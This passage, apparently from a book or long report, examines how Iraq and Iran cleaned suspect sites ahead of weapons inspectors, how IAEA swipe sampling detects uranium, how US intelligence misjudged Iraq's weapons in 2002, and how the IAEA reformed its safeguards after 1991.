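The SSO also had secrets that could look like weapons work. According to the Iraq Survey Group, it ran a laboratory with chemistry and biology departments to test Saddam's food. Iraq had declared that the laboratory belonged to the Ministry of Trade, and Qusay planned to deny that the SSO owned it even if inspectors confronted him. In September 1997 inspectors obtained an SSO document about dual-use biological activities and materials. If it came from the food laboratory, the SSO had lied about the document's origin to protect Saddam from poisoners rather than to hide a weapon.

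Koblentz's argument does not explain everything Iraq did. The Air Force record concerned a war that had ended in 1988 and would hardly have helped anyone find Saddam. Iraq may have seized the record because it contradicted an official declaration, or because officials did not want to admit another false statement. The secret missile imports of 1995 were real weapons work. But searchers found no large hidden stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, which makes Koblentz's explanation of the blocked gates and convoys of 1996 to 1998 more likely than UNSCOM's.

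## Cleaning a site before inspectors arrive

A state that keeps inspectors waiting gains time to remove evidence from the site. In an hour, staff can burn papers or drive away with a box of computer disks. In a day or two, crews can load heavy equipment onto trucks, as Iraq did with its calutrons at Abu Ghraib. In a few weeks, they can demolish a laboratory and bulldoze the ground. In a year, they can also strip contaminated walls, carry off the topsoil and pave the ground. The slower jobs are more thorough, but they require trucks and diggers outdoors, which satellites can photograph.

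### How much warning the rules give

Inspection agreements differ widely in how much notice states get before inspectors arrive. The notice periods for the Additional Protocol come from the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, which also says that the IAEA may give less than two hours' notice in exceptional circumstances.

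| Agreement | Notice | If the state objects |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | 24 hours; 2 hours for some visits to declared facilities | No deadline for settling the dispute |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | Some access within 108 hours of the team's arrival |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, undeclared sites | 24 hours | Access within 24 days of the IAEA's request |
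| UNSCOM in Iraq | None by road; 15 hours by helicopter | No right to refuse |

The time limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention add up to five days. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, which is meant to make that time less useful for cleaning it. Nobody knows how well this would work, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

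Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access. If they failed, a commission of the deal's members had another 7 days to decide, and Iran then had 3 days to comply. Critics said that Iran could clean a site in those 24 days. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, replied that inspectors would still find traces of uranium. He was right about work with uranium, but a state could also use the time to clear a workshop that had tested explosives or made centrifuge parts without using uranium. Iran would also have warning before the 24 days began, because the IAEA would formally request access only after asking for an explanation and finding it unsatisfactory.

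UNSCOM had the strongest inspection rights, but Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice for helicopter flights so it could stand down its air defences. Tucker writes that inspectors tried to hide their target by reserving a large block of airspace. Iraq still had 15 hours to clear any secret site within that block.

### Iraq's demolitions and standoffs

Iraq did some of its most thorough cleaning before inspectors had asked to see anything. At the Tuwaitha research centre, it razed a large hall where it had tested calutrons, then covered the ground with dirt, all before the first IAEA team arrived in 1991. At other nuclear sites, crews poured concrete over distinctive features and painted the floors to defeat sampling.

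The first biological inspection of Salman Pak, Iraq's biological research site, took place in August 1991. About two weeks earlier, crews tore down buildings there that the Gulf War bombing had left undamaged. The buildings had held fermenters, a small incinerator and a steel chamber for tests in which animals inhaled germs. The crews crushed the chamber and left it at a dump several kilometres away. They also bulldozed the site, covered it with fresh dirt and burned large quantities of documents.

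The inspectors found ashes and melted binders. Iraqi officials gave them some research papers and hand-drawn sketches of the demolished buildings, and said that bombs had destroyed all the other records. This was hard to believe, because Iraq had just demolished the buildings that the bombs had missed. But the inspectors could not prove what had happened in those buildings, and Iraq kept denying its biological weapons program until 1995.

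Later, Iraq had to clean buildings while inspectors stood outside. On 5 July 1992, UNSCOM asked to enter the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad after a tip that it held records of the missile program. Iraq refused for 17 days, according to Tucker, and agreed only when the Security Council threatened military action. Inspectors watched the building from their vehicles for most of that time, but withdrew after a man attacked one of them, and several days passed before another team went in. That team found no missile records, and by then nobody could tell whether the tip had been wrong or Iraq had removed them.

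The standoff at the Irrigation Ministry on 8 March 1996 lasted 18 hours. The 43-member team camped outside and photographed everyone who came or went, until Iraq agreed to let a smaller group search for missile documents. Inside, the inspectors found a burning incinerator. Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Nizar Hamdoon, said that "every building has some kind of smoke coming out". Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, admitted that Iraq had probably destroyed any incriminating documents there.

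Inspectors at a gate can stop people from driving away with equipment, but not from burning paper indoors. Three days later the same team waited 11 hours to search an underground Republican Guard barracks southeast of Baghdad for Scud launchers. A launcher is the size of a large truck and can't be burned indoors like paper, so guarding the exits was more useful there than at the ministry.

Iraq also caused delays during inspections. At Salman Pak, soldiers put live munitions and a radioactive source inside bunkers that a team was about to search, and the team had to wait while specialists made the bunkers safe. When inspectors wanted to dig up a nearby field, Muslim clergymen spent two hours pleading with them not to disturb graves. The inspectors eventually dug there and found nothing incriminating.

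### What a swipe can find

Unlike papers, which burn completely, uranium dust is very hard to remove. The IAEA relied on this in 2003 at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where it suspected that Iran had tested centrifuges. Iran said it had only made centrifuge parts there. It allowed inspectors to look around but not to take samples until August. By then, crews had renovated the workshop so heavily that the agency warned the sample results might be less accurate.

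The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1998 and 2002. Some of the particles were highly enriched, which might have meant that Iran was making bomb material. Iran said these had arrived on imported second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA later sampled similar parts supplied by Pakistan, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation. The sampling at the site exposed a false statement about the tests, but it did not show that Iran could make highly enriched uranium.

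To take a sample, an inspector opens a kit packed in a clean room, puts on fresh gloves and wipes a cotton cloth about 10 centimetres square over places where dust collects, such as ledges and air ducts. The inspector takes several swipes from each spot so that laboratories can repeat the test, and seals each cloth inside two bags to keep out other dust. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, first screens the cloths for radiation. It then sends them to laboratories in member states under code numbers, so that staff there do not know where the cloths came from.

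Technicians can dissolve the whole cloth and measure its average composition, but a few grains of enriched uranium may not show up in the average. Particle analysis measures the grains separately. The technicians transfer the dust to a small disc, find the grains that contain uranium and aim a narrow beam of ions at each one. The beam knocks charged atoms off the grain, and a mass spectrometer sorts them by weight to give the share of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent, so a grain with 20 percent must have come from an enrichment plant.

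A rough calculation shows why cleaning often fails. A milligram of uranium dioxide, ground into spheres a thousandth of a millimetre across, makes about 170 million particles. Suppose this dust settles evenly in a workshop and a crew removes 99.999 percent of it, leaving about 1,700 particles. If inspectors wipe the surfaces with ten cloths, and each cloth covers a thousandth of the total area and picks up everything it touches, they can expect to collect about 17 particles. Real cloths pick up less, and dust does not settle evenly, but inspectors can choose the corners where it gathers. To do much better, the crew has to strip out the contaminated surfaces.

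Sampling works only if the suspected activity left particles behind. Modeling a warhead on a computer leaves no uranium. Engineers can also use another metal in place of uranium when they test the explosives that would compress a bomb's core, and traces of ordinary explosives at a military site are not suspicious. But if they use uranium, the blast may scatter particles that inspectors can find years later.

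### Two sites in Tehran

Lavizan-Shian was a research site in Tehran with links to Iran's military. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) reports that crews demolished it in late 2003 and early 2004. Their organization, the Institute for Science and International Security, published satellite images of the demolition, which the IAEA used to request access. Inspectors visited in June 2004, but Iran would not let them examine the rubble it had taken away. Iran said the city of Tehran had wanted the land back, and Iran provided documents about the dispute.

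The IAEA reported results from soil and vegetation samples that year, although Albright and colleagues write that the cleaning made environmental sampling impossible. The agency found no nuclear material, but cautioned that the demolition would have made any very hard to detect. The caution was justified, because in May 2025 the agency concluded that workers at Lavizan-Shian had drilled and processed natural uranium at least twice in 2003 to make neutron sources, devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb. By 2025 the agency had much more information, including an archive of Iranian documents that Israeli agents had stolen in 2018 and that Iran called a forgery.

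Iran was less thorough with Turquzabad, an open-air storage yard on the edge of Tehran. In a September 2018 speech, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called it a secret nuclear warehouse. When the IAEA first entered the site the following February, the shipping containers had gone, but inspectors found particles of processed uranium. Satellite images showed containers moving in and out between 2010 and 2018.

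The IAEA traced some of the contents to Varamin, a small plant that had converted uranium into other chemical forms until Iran closed it in late 2003 or early 2004. Workers had sorted the equipment by how contaminated it was and how badly they would need it again, then packed it into 13 containers, 5 of which Iran considered "essential". When inspectors reached Varamin in 2020, about 16 years after the cleaning, they still found uranium particles. Moving the equipment had also contaminated a second site.

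Inspectors sampled a fourth site in 2020, an explosives testing area that the IAEA calls Marivan. Iran had demolished the support buildings there after the agency first brought up the site in 2019. Inspectors found uranium particles there too, but could not enter a control bunker, which Iran later demolished. By the IAEA's account, it requested access to Varamin and Marivan in January 2020 and did not get in until August and September. Throughout that period, Iran was applying the Additional Protocol, which provides for access on 24 hours' notice.

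Iran may also have known what the inspectors would ask. The agency reported in 2025 that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions the agency planned to ask at upcoming inspections. Albright and colleagues say the report did not explain how Iran got the documents.

### The IAEA's conclusions of 2025

In a report of 31 May 2025, the agency concluded that Lavizan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It also concluded that Iran had stored nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). The agency did not know where the contents had gone.

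These conclusions draw on many kinds of evidence because the swipes alone could not support them all. The IAEA believes that in 2003 engineers set off four full-scale explosive systems of the kind a bomb needs, which a uranium particle at Marivan cannot prove. The IAEA could not determine whether Iran then conducted a "cold test", a test of a complete device with natural or depleted uranium in place of bomb material, at Marivan.

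The swipes are strongest as evidence that somebody handled uranium at places Iran had not declared. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told its board that Iran had not credibly explained the uranium particles found at Varamin, Marivan or Turquzabad (UN News, 2025). The agency had stopped treating its questions about Marivan and Lavizan-Shian as outstanding, but Albright and colleagues point out that it did not consider them resolved. Iran argued, in a reply that the IAEA circulated to its members, that conclusions without verifiable and authentic evidence were politically motivated.

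On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found that Iran had broken its obligations, and its resolution listed "sanitizing locations" among Iran's failures (IAEA, 2025). The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 because of this finding about undeclared sites as well as the dispute over the bombed plants (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

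Iran has not helped the agency settle the older questions since then. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran did not engage with these questions in the months before June 2026. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency was still monitoring places connected with the former program, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. He said monitoring could not replace visiting them.

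### What cleaning proves

Satellite images of Lavizan-Shian showed the IAEA where to ask for access, so the demolition helped expose the site. Images can also show how a site was cleaned. Scraping away soil, for example, makes more sense if a state fears contamination than if it only wants to remove a machine.

Parchin, a large military complex southeast of Tehran, shows how little satellite images of a cleanup may settle. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a building there in about 2000 for explosive tests related to nuclear weapons. It asked to visit in early 2012, and Iran refused. Satellite images soon showed water running from the building. Later images showed that crews had demolished nearby structures and scraped earth from more than 25 hectares. Removing only 10 centimetres of soil from that area would fill 2,500 ten-cubic-metre trucks.

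Iran let the IAEA obtain samples in September 2015, while the two were trying to close the investigation into Iran's past weapons work. Iranian technicians took the swipe samples and the IAEA monitored them. Critics objected that a suspect was collecting the evidence, while the agency said the procedure met its standards. Grossi's predecessor, Yukiya Amano, then visited the building and found no chamber inside.

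The samples contained two particles of natural uranium that seemed to have been processed. The IAEA said this was too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. It also said that its evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building was used to store chemicals, and that the work since 2012 had seriously damaged its ability to check. Albright and colleagues state more definitely that Iran tested some of its neutron sources in a chamber at Parchin.

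The earthworks began soon after the IAEA asked to visit, which counts against Iran. But a state might also clean a military site to hide conventional missile work, or renovate it for reasons unrelated to inspectors. Even if Iran was hiding nuclear weapons work, the photographs could not show whether crews had removed an explosive chamber, contaminated soil or both, or where any of it went. To find that out, inspectors need older images of the site, records, or accounts from people who took part.

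In Syria, a change of government gave inspectors another chance to inspect a cleaned site. Israel bombed a building near Deir Ezzor in 2007, and Syria cleared the ruins and built over them before letting the IAEA in. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a nuclear reactor. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog says finds uranium particles at Syria site* (2025) reports that the agency kept investigating and has since found more uranium particles. After Assad fell, the new authorities told the IAEA about a store of a few tons of nuclear material. L'Orient Today's *Nuclear material found in Syria will remain in the country, minister says* reports that Grossi visited Deir Ezzor in 2026 and said extensive excavation was under way there.

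## Mistaking missing weapons for hidden ones: Iraq, 2002–2003

If a state has cleaned out sites before, inspectors who find an empty building can't easily tell whether the state cleared it or it never held anything. American intelligence agencies faced this problem with Iraq in 2002. Iraq had hidden weapons, lied about them and destroyed the records. The agencies concluded that it still had much of what it could not account for, and they were wrong about nearly all of it.

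### The October 2002 estimate

On 9 September 2002 Senator Richard Durbin asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons to be completed within three weeks. These estimates are formal joint judgments by all the intelligence agencies and normally take several months. The agencies finished this one in early October, after a single long meeting to settle their differences. President George W. Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to investigate what had gone wrong. Its *Case Study* compares the estimate with what the Iraq Survey Group found after the invasion of March 2003.

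| Subject | US agencies, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a weapon within the decade | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants to make more | Stocks probably destroyed in 1991 and 1992; no sign of mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes | No substantial stocks and no credible sign of production after 1991 |
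| Missiles | Some flew farther than the UN allowed | Correct |

The agencies had been more cautious before October 2002. In December 2000 they still thought Iraq had taken no major steps to restart its nuclear program. Their earlier estimates said Iraq could have biological weapons, but in their October 2002 estimate they wrote with "high confidence" that it had them. They were also writing a public paper for the White House, and editors trying to make the two texts agree dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's summary. Readers who saw only the summary got a firmer message than the evidence justified.

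### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and stayed until 18 March 2003, just before the invasion. UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM, reported 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. It found some empty chemical warheads left over from the old program but no evidence that Iraq had restarted work on chemical or biological weapons. It also ruled that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the UN's range limit, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of them under supervision.

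Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March that his inspectors had made 218 visits to 141 sites and had seen no plausible sign of a revived nuclear program. The IAEA had also examined documents describing a sale of 500 tons of uranium from Niger to Iraq and immediately recognised them as forgeries. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The documents had reached the US embassy in Rome the previous October, but the CIA took months to check them.

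None of this proved that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had handed over the Air Force record that its officials seized from inspectors in 1998, but it left about 6,500 chemical bombs unexplained. Those bombs would have held roughly 1,000 tonnes of agent. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the council in February 2003 that this agent might exist, but that nobody should jump to the conclusion that it did. American analysts had counted similar gaps in Iraq's accounts as support for their judgment that it had weapons.

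### The search after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group had about 1,600 people and a pre-war list of more than 500 suspect sites. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, replaced David Kay as the group's senior adviser in January 2004. He writes in *Finding the Truth* that the teams found materials and activities that Iraq should have declared to the UN, but no stockpiles. Looters had reached many of the sites first. New tips about hidden weapons almost never proved useful, and many came from people hoping for a reward.

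The group therefore relied heavily on captured documents and on interviews with hundreds of Iraqis, including Saddam Hussein. The only chemical weapons it found were a few munitions made before 1990. In the final report of the Iraq Survey Group (2004), Duelfer judged that any later surprise would most likely be biological, because that work needs little space and leaves few signatures. He thought such a surprise very unlikely, since somebody involved would probably have revealed it. The group never determined whether Iraq had moved any weapons material abroad before the war.

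The evidence about Saddam's plans is weaker. Many officials told the Iraq Survey Group that he meant to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run the uranium enrichment program, believed this too but had never heard Saddam say it explicitly. Duelfer argued that Saddam ruled by hints, so the lack of a written order is little evidence either way. He may well be right, but the claim about Saddam's intentions then depends on what officials remembered or guessed.

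### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In early 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of tubes made of a high-strength alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA thought that Iraq would use the tubes as rotors, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. Everyone agreed that both uses were possible, so the dispute was over which was more likely.

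The tubes exactly matched the dimensions of those in Iraq's rockets, including the thickness of the walls, and Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy in the rockets. The tubes would have needed substantial reworking to serve as centrifuge rotors, and would still have performed badly. An American laboratory calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, because each would do at most a quarter of the work of Iraq's best pre-war design. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges.

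The US Army's conventional weapons specialists reinforced the mistake by advising that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. They did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them the year before. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story".

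However, Iraq had asked for more precise tubes than its rockets seemed to need, and just before the war it was accepting less precise ones from its own factories. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this largely to fear and bad management. The rockets were inaccurate, the head of the arms industry wanted quick results, and engineers who were afraid of blame tightened the specifications without finding the cause.

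### Curveball

The claim about mobile biological plants came mostly from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball" who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He said Iraq had put equipment for making biological agents on trucks to evade inspectors. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not try to check whether he was honest, because its officials thought that was a job for the analysts who read the reports.

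There were warnings about Curveball from the start. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a terrible hangover and wondered how reliable he was. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator, though it still thought much of his account was true. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks had taken. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

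That autumn, according to a senior CIA officer, a representative of the intelligence service handling Curveball said privately that the source might be making things up. In December a CIA operations officer argued at a meeting that nobody should rely on him. The agency's biological weapons analyst disagreed and prevailed, pointing out that his reports were detailed and technically accurate. Contractors had also shown that the design he described would work. This suggested that he understood the equipment, but it did not show that Iraq had built it.

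The estimate cited several sources for the mobile plants, which made the evidence look broader than it was. Besides Curveball there were three, and each had supplied only one report. One retracted his story in 2003. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report. Secretary of State Colin Powell heard none of these doubts before he described the mobile plants to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004. The invading forces had found two trailers that Curveball said contained familiar parts, but the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

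Better engineering analysis would have corrected the mistake about the tubes, because the tubes were real and the facts about them were available, but it would not have exposed Curveball, whose story was technically sound. To expose him, the Americans needed to question him, find out what he could have seen, and tell the people using his reports how little other evidence there was.

### What an empty search should change

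In both cases analysts explained away contrary evidence as Iraqi deception. The CIA went further in a memorandum to a senior policymaker about the mobile plants, writing that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden." Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, the failed searches should have made the CIA less confident that the plants existed.

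P(W | E) = P(E | W) × P(W) ÷ [P(E | W) × P(W) + P(E | N) × P(N)]

Here W means that Iraq has weapons, N that it has none, and E that a search finds nothing. P(W) is the probability the analyst assigns to W before the search, and P(W | E) is the probability the analyst should assign to W after the search finds nothing. If Iraq has no weapons, every search finds nothing, so P(E | N) is 1.

Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that Iraq has weapons, and thinks a search would find nothing 90 percent of the time even if it does. After one empty search, the analyst should still be about 78 percent sure, since 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.2) ≈ 0.78. The table shows how the result changes if searches are better or worse at finding weapons. All the figures are invented.

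| Chance that a search of a guilty Iraq finds nothing | Belief after one empty search | Belief after five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | About 1% |
| 90% | 78% | 70% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, Iraq hides its weapons perfectly. No number of empty searches can then change the analyst's mind, so inspections can't test the belief that the weapons exist. The reasoning in the CIA's memorandum is worse, because an empty search is counted as evidence that the weapons exist. It can't be, since an empty search is never more likely if the weapons exist than if they don't.

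Even if each search had a 90 percent chance of missing the weapons, 50 empty searches would reduce the analyst's belief that they exist to about 2 percent. But this calculation, like the table, assumes that the searches are independent. If inspectors choose all their targets from the same bad list, or if the state always knows where they are going, the tenth empty search adds little to the first. The hundreds of visits in 2002 and 2003 were therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent searches would have been.

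Inspectors are also more likely to miss some weapons than others. Enriching uranium leaves particles that are hard to remove, and hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent need storage and guards, but a small stock of biological agent could fit in a refrigerator. By March 2003, the inspections should have lowered confidence in the nuclear claim considerably, and in the biological claim less.

Analysts had some reason to think weapons could be missed, because they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991. But they probably underrated the inspectors. Kay, a leading critic of UN inspections before the war, told Arms Control Today in 2004 that he had changed his mind after talking to Iraqis. They had noticed how much the inspectors of the 1990s were finding despite Iraq's obstruction, while the inspectors had mostly noticed the obstruction.

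The WMD Commission blamed analysts for letting their initial suspicion that Iraq still had weapons harden until they required proof that it had none, though it did not blame them for the suspicion itself. Analysts also had little new evidence. A CIA review found that the pre-war analysis relied heavily on information from before the inspectors left in late 1998.

### Why Iraq looked guilty

*Misreading Intentions*, an internal CIA study finished in January 2006, examined how Iraq's behaviour had misled the agency (National Security Archive, 2012). In a passage quoted by *Time*, the study says that Iraqi leaders "panicked" when the 1991 inspections proved tougher than expected, and that this led them to destroy weapons in secret. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Amir al-Saadi, one of Saddam's advisers, later said that this decision, which left Iraq without proof that the weapons were gone,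 had harmed the country about as much as the invasion of Kuwait.

The CIA study dates the next change to August 1995, when Iraq decided to disclose more and cooperate better after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan, where he told inspectors that the weapons were gone. PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) quotes the study's conclusion that by the end of that year Iraq's statements were "for the most part, accurate", though UNSCOM caught Iraqi officials in further lies in 1997 and 1998. Even the honest statements did Iraq little good, because they required it to admit earlier lies, and analysts took each admission as a reminder of how well it could hide things.

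Some of Iraq's attempts to comply also sounded like concealment. Powell played the Security Council a recording in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. A US military study of captured Iraqi records later concluded that such orders were part of an effort to obey the UN by making sure that nothing from the old programs remained for inspectors to find. An officer checking that no old chemical shells had been left behind might use much the same words as one hiding them, and American listeners had spent years hearing orders to hide weapons.

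Iraq's leaders could not easily have escaped this position by telling the truth. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that they saw no good choice because both further revelations and continued denial made the UN unlikely to lift its sanctions. She adds that Saddam had trouble controlling the officials who were supposed to carry out his policy. He ordered full cooperation in August 1995, yet officials kept behaving as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar she gave, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*.

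Their behaviour makes more sense from a subordinate's position. In 1991 Kamel had ordered a senior scientist to keep a set of nuclear documents and some equipment. In 1996 a man in that position would have been disobeying Saddam by keeping the papers, but handing them over would have exposed an old secret and perhaps embarrassed the government. Saddam often left his wishes unstated, so officials could not be sure which choice he would punish. Koblentz argues that Iraq blocked inspectors to protect Saddam himself, which would have given the security services a further reason for secrecy, unrelated to weapons.

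### Whether Saddam wanted to be suspected

Another explanation is that Saddam deliberately left his enemies unsure whether Iraq had banned weapons, a policy sometimes called deterrence by ambiguity. Duelfer writes that senior Iraqis credited chemical weapons and missiles with forcing Iran to end its war with Iraq in 1988. They also believed that Iraq's weapons had helped dissuade the United States from overthrowing Saddam in 1991. After his capture, Saddam told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out.

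This explanation fits the years from 1998 to 2002, when Iraq refused to let inspectors back in, but it fits the last months before the war poorly. In those months Iraq admitted the inspectors, declared in December 2002 that it had no banned weapons, and destroyed missiles it could have used against an invader. A government that wanted to be feared is unlikely to have done this while American troops were gathering in Kuwait.

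Saddam may have thought he could worry Iran without misleading Washington. According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, he misjudged American intentions partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If so, he might have assumed the CIA knew the weapons were gone. Fear of Iran probably contributed to Iraq's secrecy, but the CIA study and Braut-Hegghammer explain more of what Iraq did, including its clumsy cooperation at the end.

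### Analytic error and political pressure

The WMD Commission found no case in which an analyst had changed a judgment because of political pressure. It told the president that the intelligence professionals "were simply wrong." The commission relied heavily on the analysts' own word, which is limited evidence because people who bend to pressure may not notice it or want to admit it. Its mandate also did not cover how politicians had used the intelligence.

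Its report contains signs of a subtler influence. One senior intelligence officer described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly took war for granted. The Department of Energy rejected the CIA's view of the tubes but still agreed, on much weaker evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. One of its analysts denied any political pressure but said the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the others. CIA weapons analysts said their managers rewarded work that supported the consensus and discouraged work that didn't.

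Both of the main errors began before 2002, which is evidence against blaming them on the push for war. The agencies raised their biological estimate in 2000, before Bush took office, because of Curveball, and the CIA adopted its theory of the tubes in 2001. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington research institute, dated the change in the assessments to 2002, which would fit the push for war better. It thought that earlier assessments had been broadly right about Iraq's nuclear and missile programs, though they overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. Intelligence services in other countries, including some whose governments opposed the war, also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them had received Curveball's reports too.

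Whether the analysts were sincere is a separate question from why the United States went to war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into those who hold that Bush and his advisers feared Iraqi weapons after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and those who hold that they used the weapons as a pretext for a war to extend American power. Much of the official record is still closed, and Stieb writes that the two camps are largely interpreting the same small body of sources.

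Explaining the intelligence failure does not require deciding between them. The analysts began with a reasonable suspicion and had too little new evidence to test it. Political interest in Iraq probably made them slower to doubt it, and afterwards the agencies were slow to admit their mistakes. By March 2005 CIA analysts accepted that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, but the agency had still not published a correction.

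## How nuclear inspection changed after Iraq

Before 1991 the IAEA missed a nuclear program in Iraq. This was the opposite of the mistake American agencies made in 2002, when they reported Iraqi weapons that did not exist. The IAEA responded to its failure by changing what states had to declare, where its inspectors could go and how it reached a judgment about a country.

### Checking only what Iraq declared

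Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections since the 1970s. About twice a year, inspectors checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre and found it all there. They had no routine right to enter other buildings at the centre, where Iraqi scientists were developing calutrons to enrich uranium. Iraq had not declared its enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat.

Iraq also tried to use its declared fuel for a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to extract the fuel's highly enriched uranium, hoping to make the bomb before the inspectors noticed. The Gulf War interrupted the work.

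The standard inspection agreement covers all nuclear material in a country, whether or not the government has declared it. In practice, the IAEA counted declared material and sent inspectors mostly where there was a lot of it. Much of its effort therefore went to Canada, Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries and showed little sign of wanting a bomb. A country with little declared material received few visits, regardless of what it was doing at undeclared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that in each case outsiders discovered the program or the state abandoned it before it had produced a weapon.

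### New uses for old powers

The IAEA's board began by making more use of the agency's existing powers. In February 1992 it confirmed that the agency could demand a special inspection at a site the state had not declared, and could rely on information from other governments in doing so.

The board also changed when states must report new plants. Until then, a state had to send the agency a plant's design only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could legally build most of an enrichment plant in secret. Under the new rule, modified Code 3.1, a state must send the design as soon as it decides to build. Iran accepted this in 2003 but said in 2007 that it was going back to the old rule, which later gave it a legal argument for having kept Fordow secret. The IAEA replied that a state could not change the rule on its own.

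North Korea soon tested the power to demand special inspections. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples from its laboratory showed that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite images showed two places where it might have hidden the waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded to inspect both. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires these inspections.

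The agency had caught a false declaration by combining its own samples with a member state's intelligence, but it still could not get in. Special inspections were also awkward to use, because demanding one amounts to a public accusation. The agency did not demand one in Syria, even after the government refused to let inspectors return to the bombed site near Deir Ezzor.

### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the agency began a wider review of its methods, called Programme 93+2. The review was meant to take two years, so that proposals would be ready for a 1995 conference on the future of the NPT.

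The agency's staff divided their proposals by whether they required new legal authority. They thought existing agreements allowed some measures, such as taking swipe samples in places that inspectors already visited. The board agreed in 1995, and the agency began using them. Other measures needed each state's consent to a new legal document. Governments negotiated its text in 1996 and 1997, and countries with large nuclear industries worried about cost and commercial secrets. The board approved the document, called the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

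### What the Additional Protocol added

A state that accepts the protocol has to declare much more than nuclear material. It must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its enrichment research, even if it uses no uranium, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must also declare factories that make centrifuge parts and report exports of specialised nuclear equipment. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to either declare or lie about the buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors never entered.

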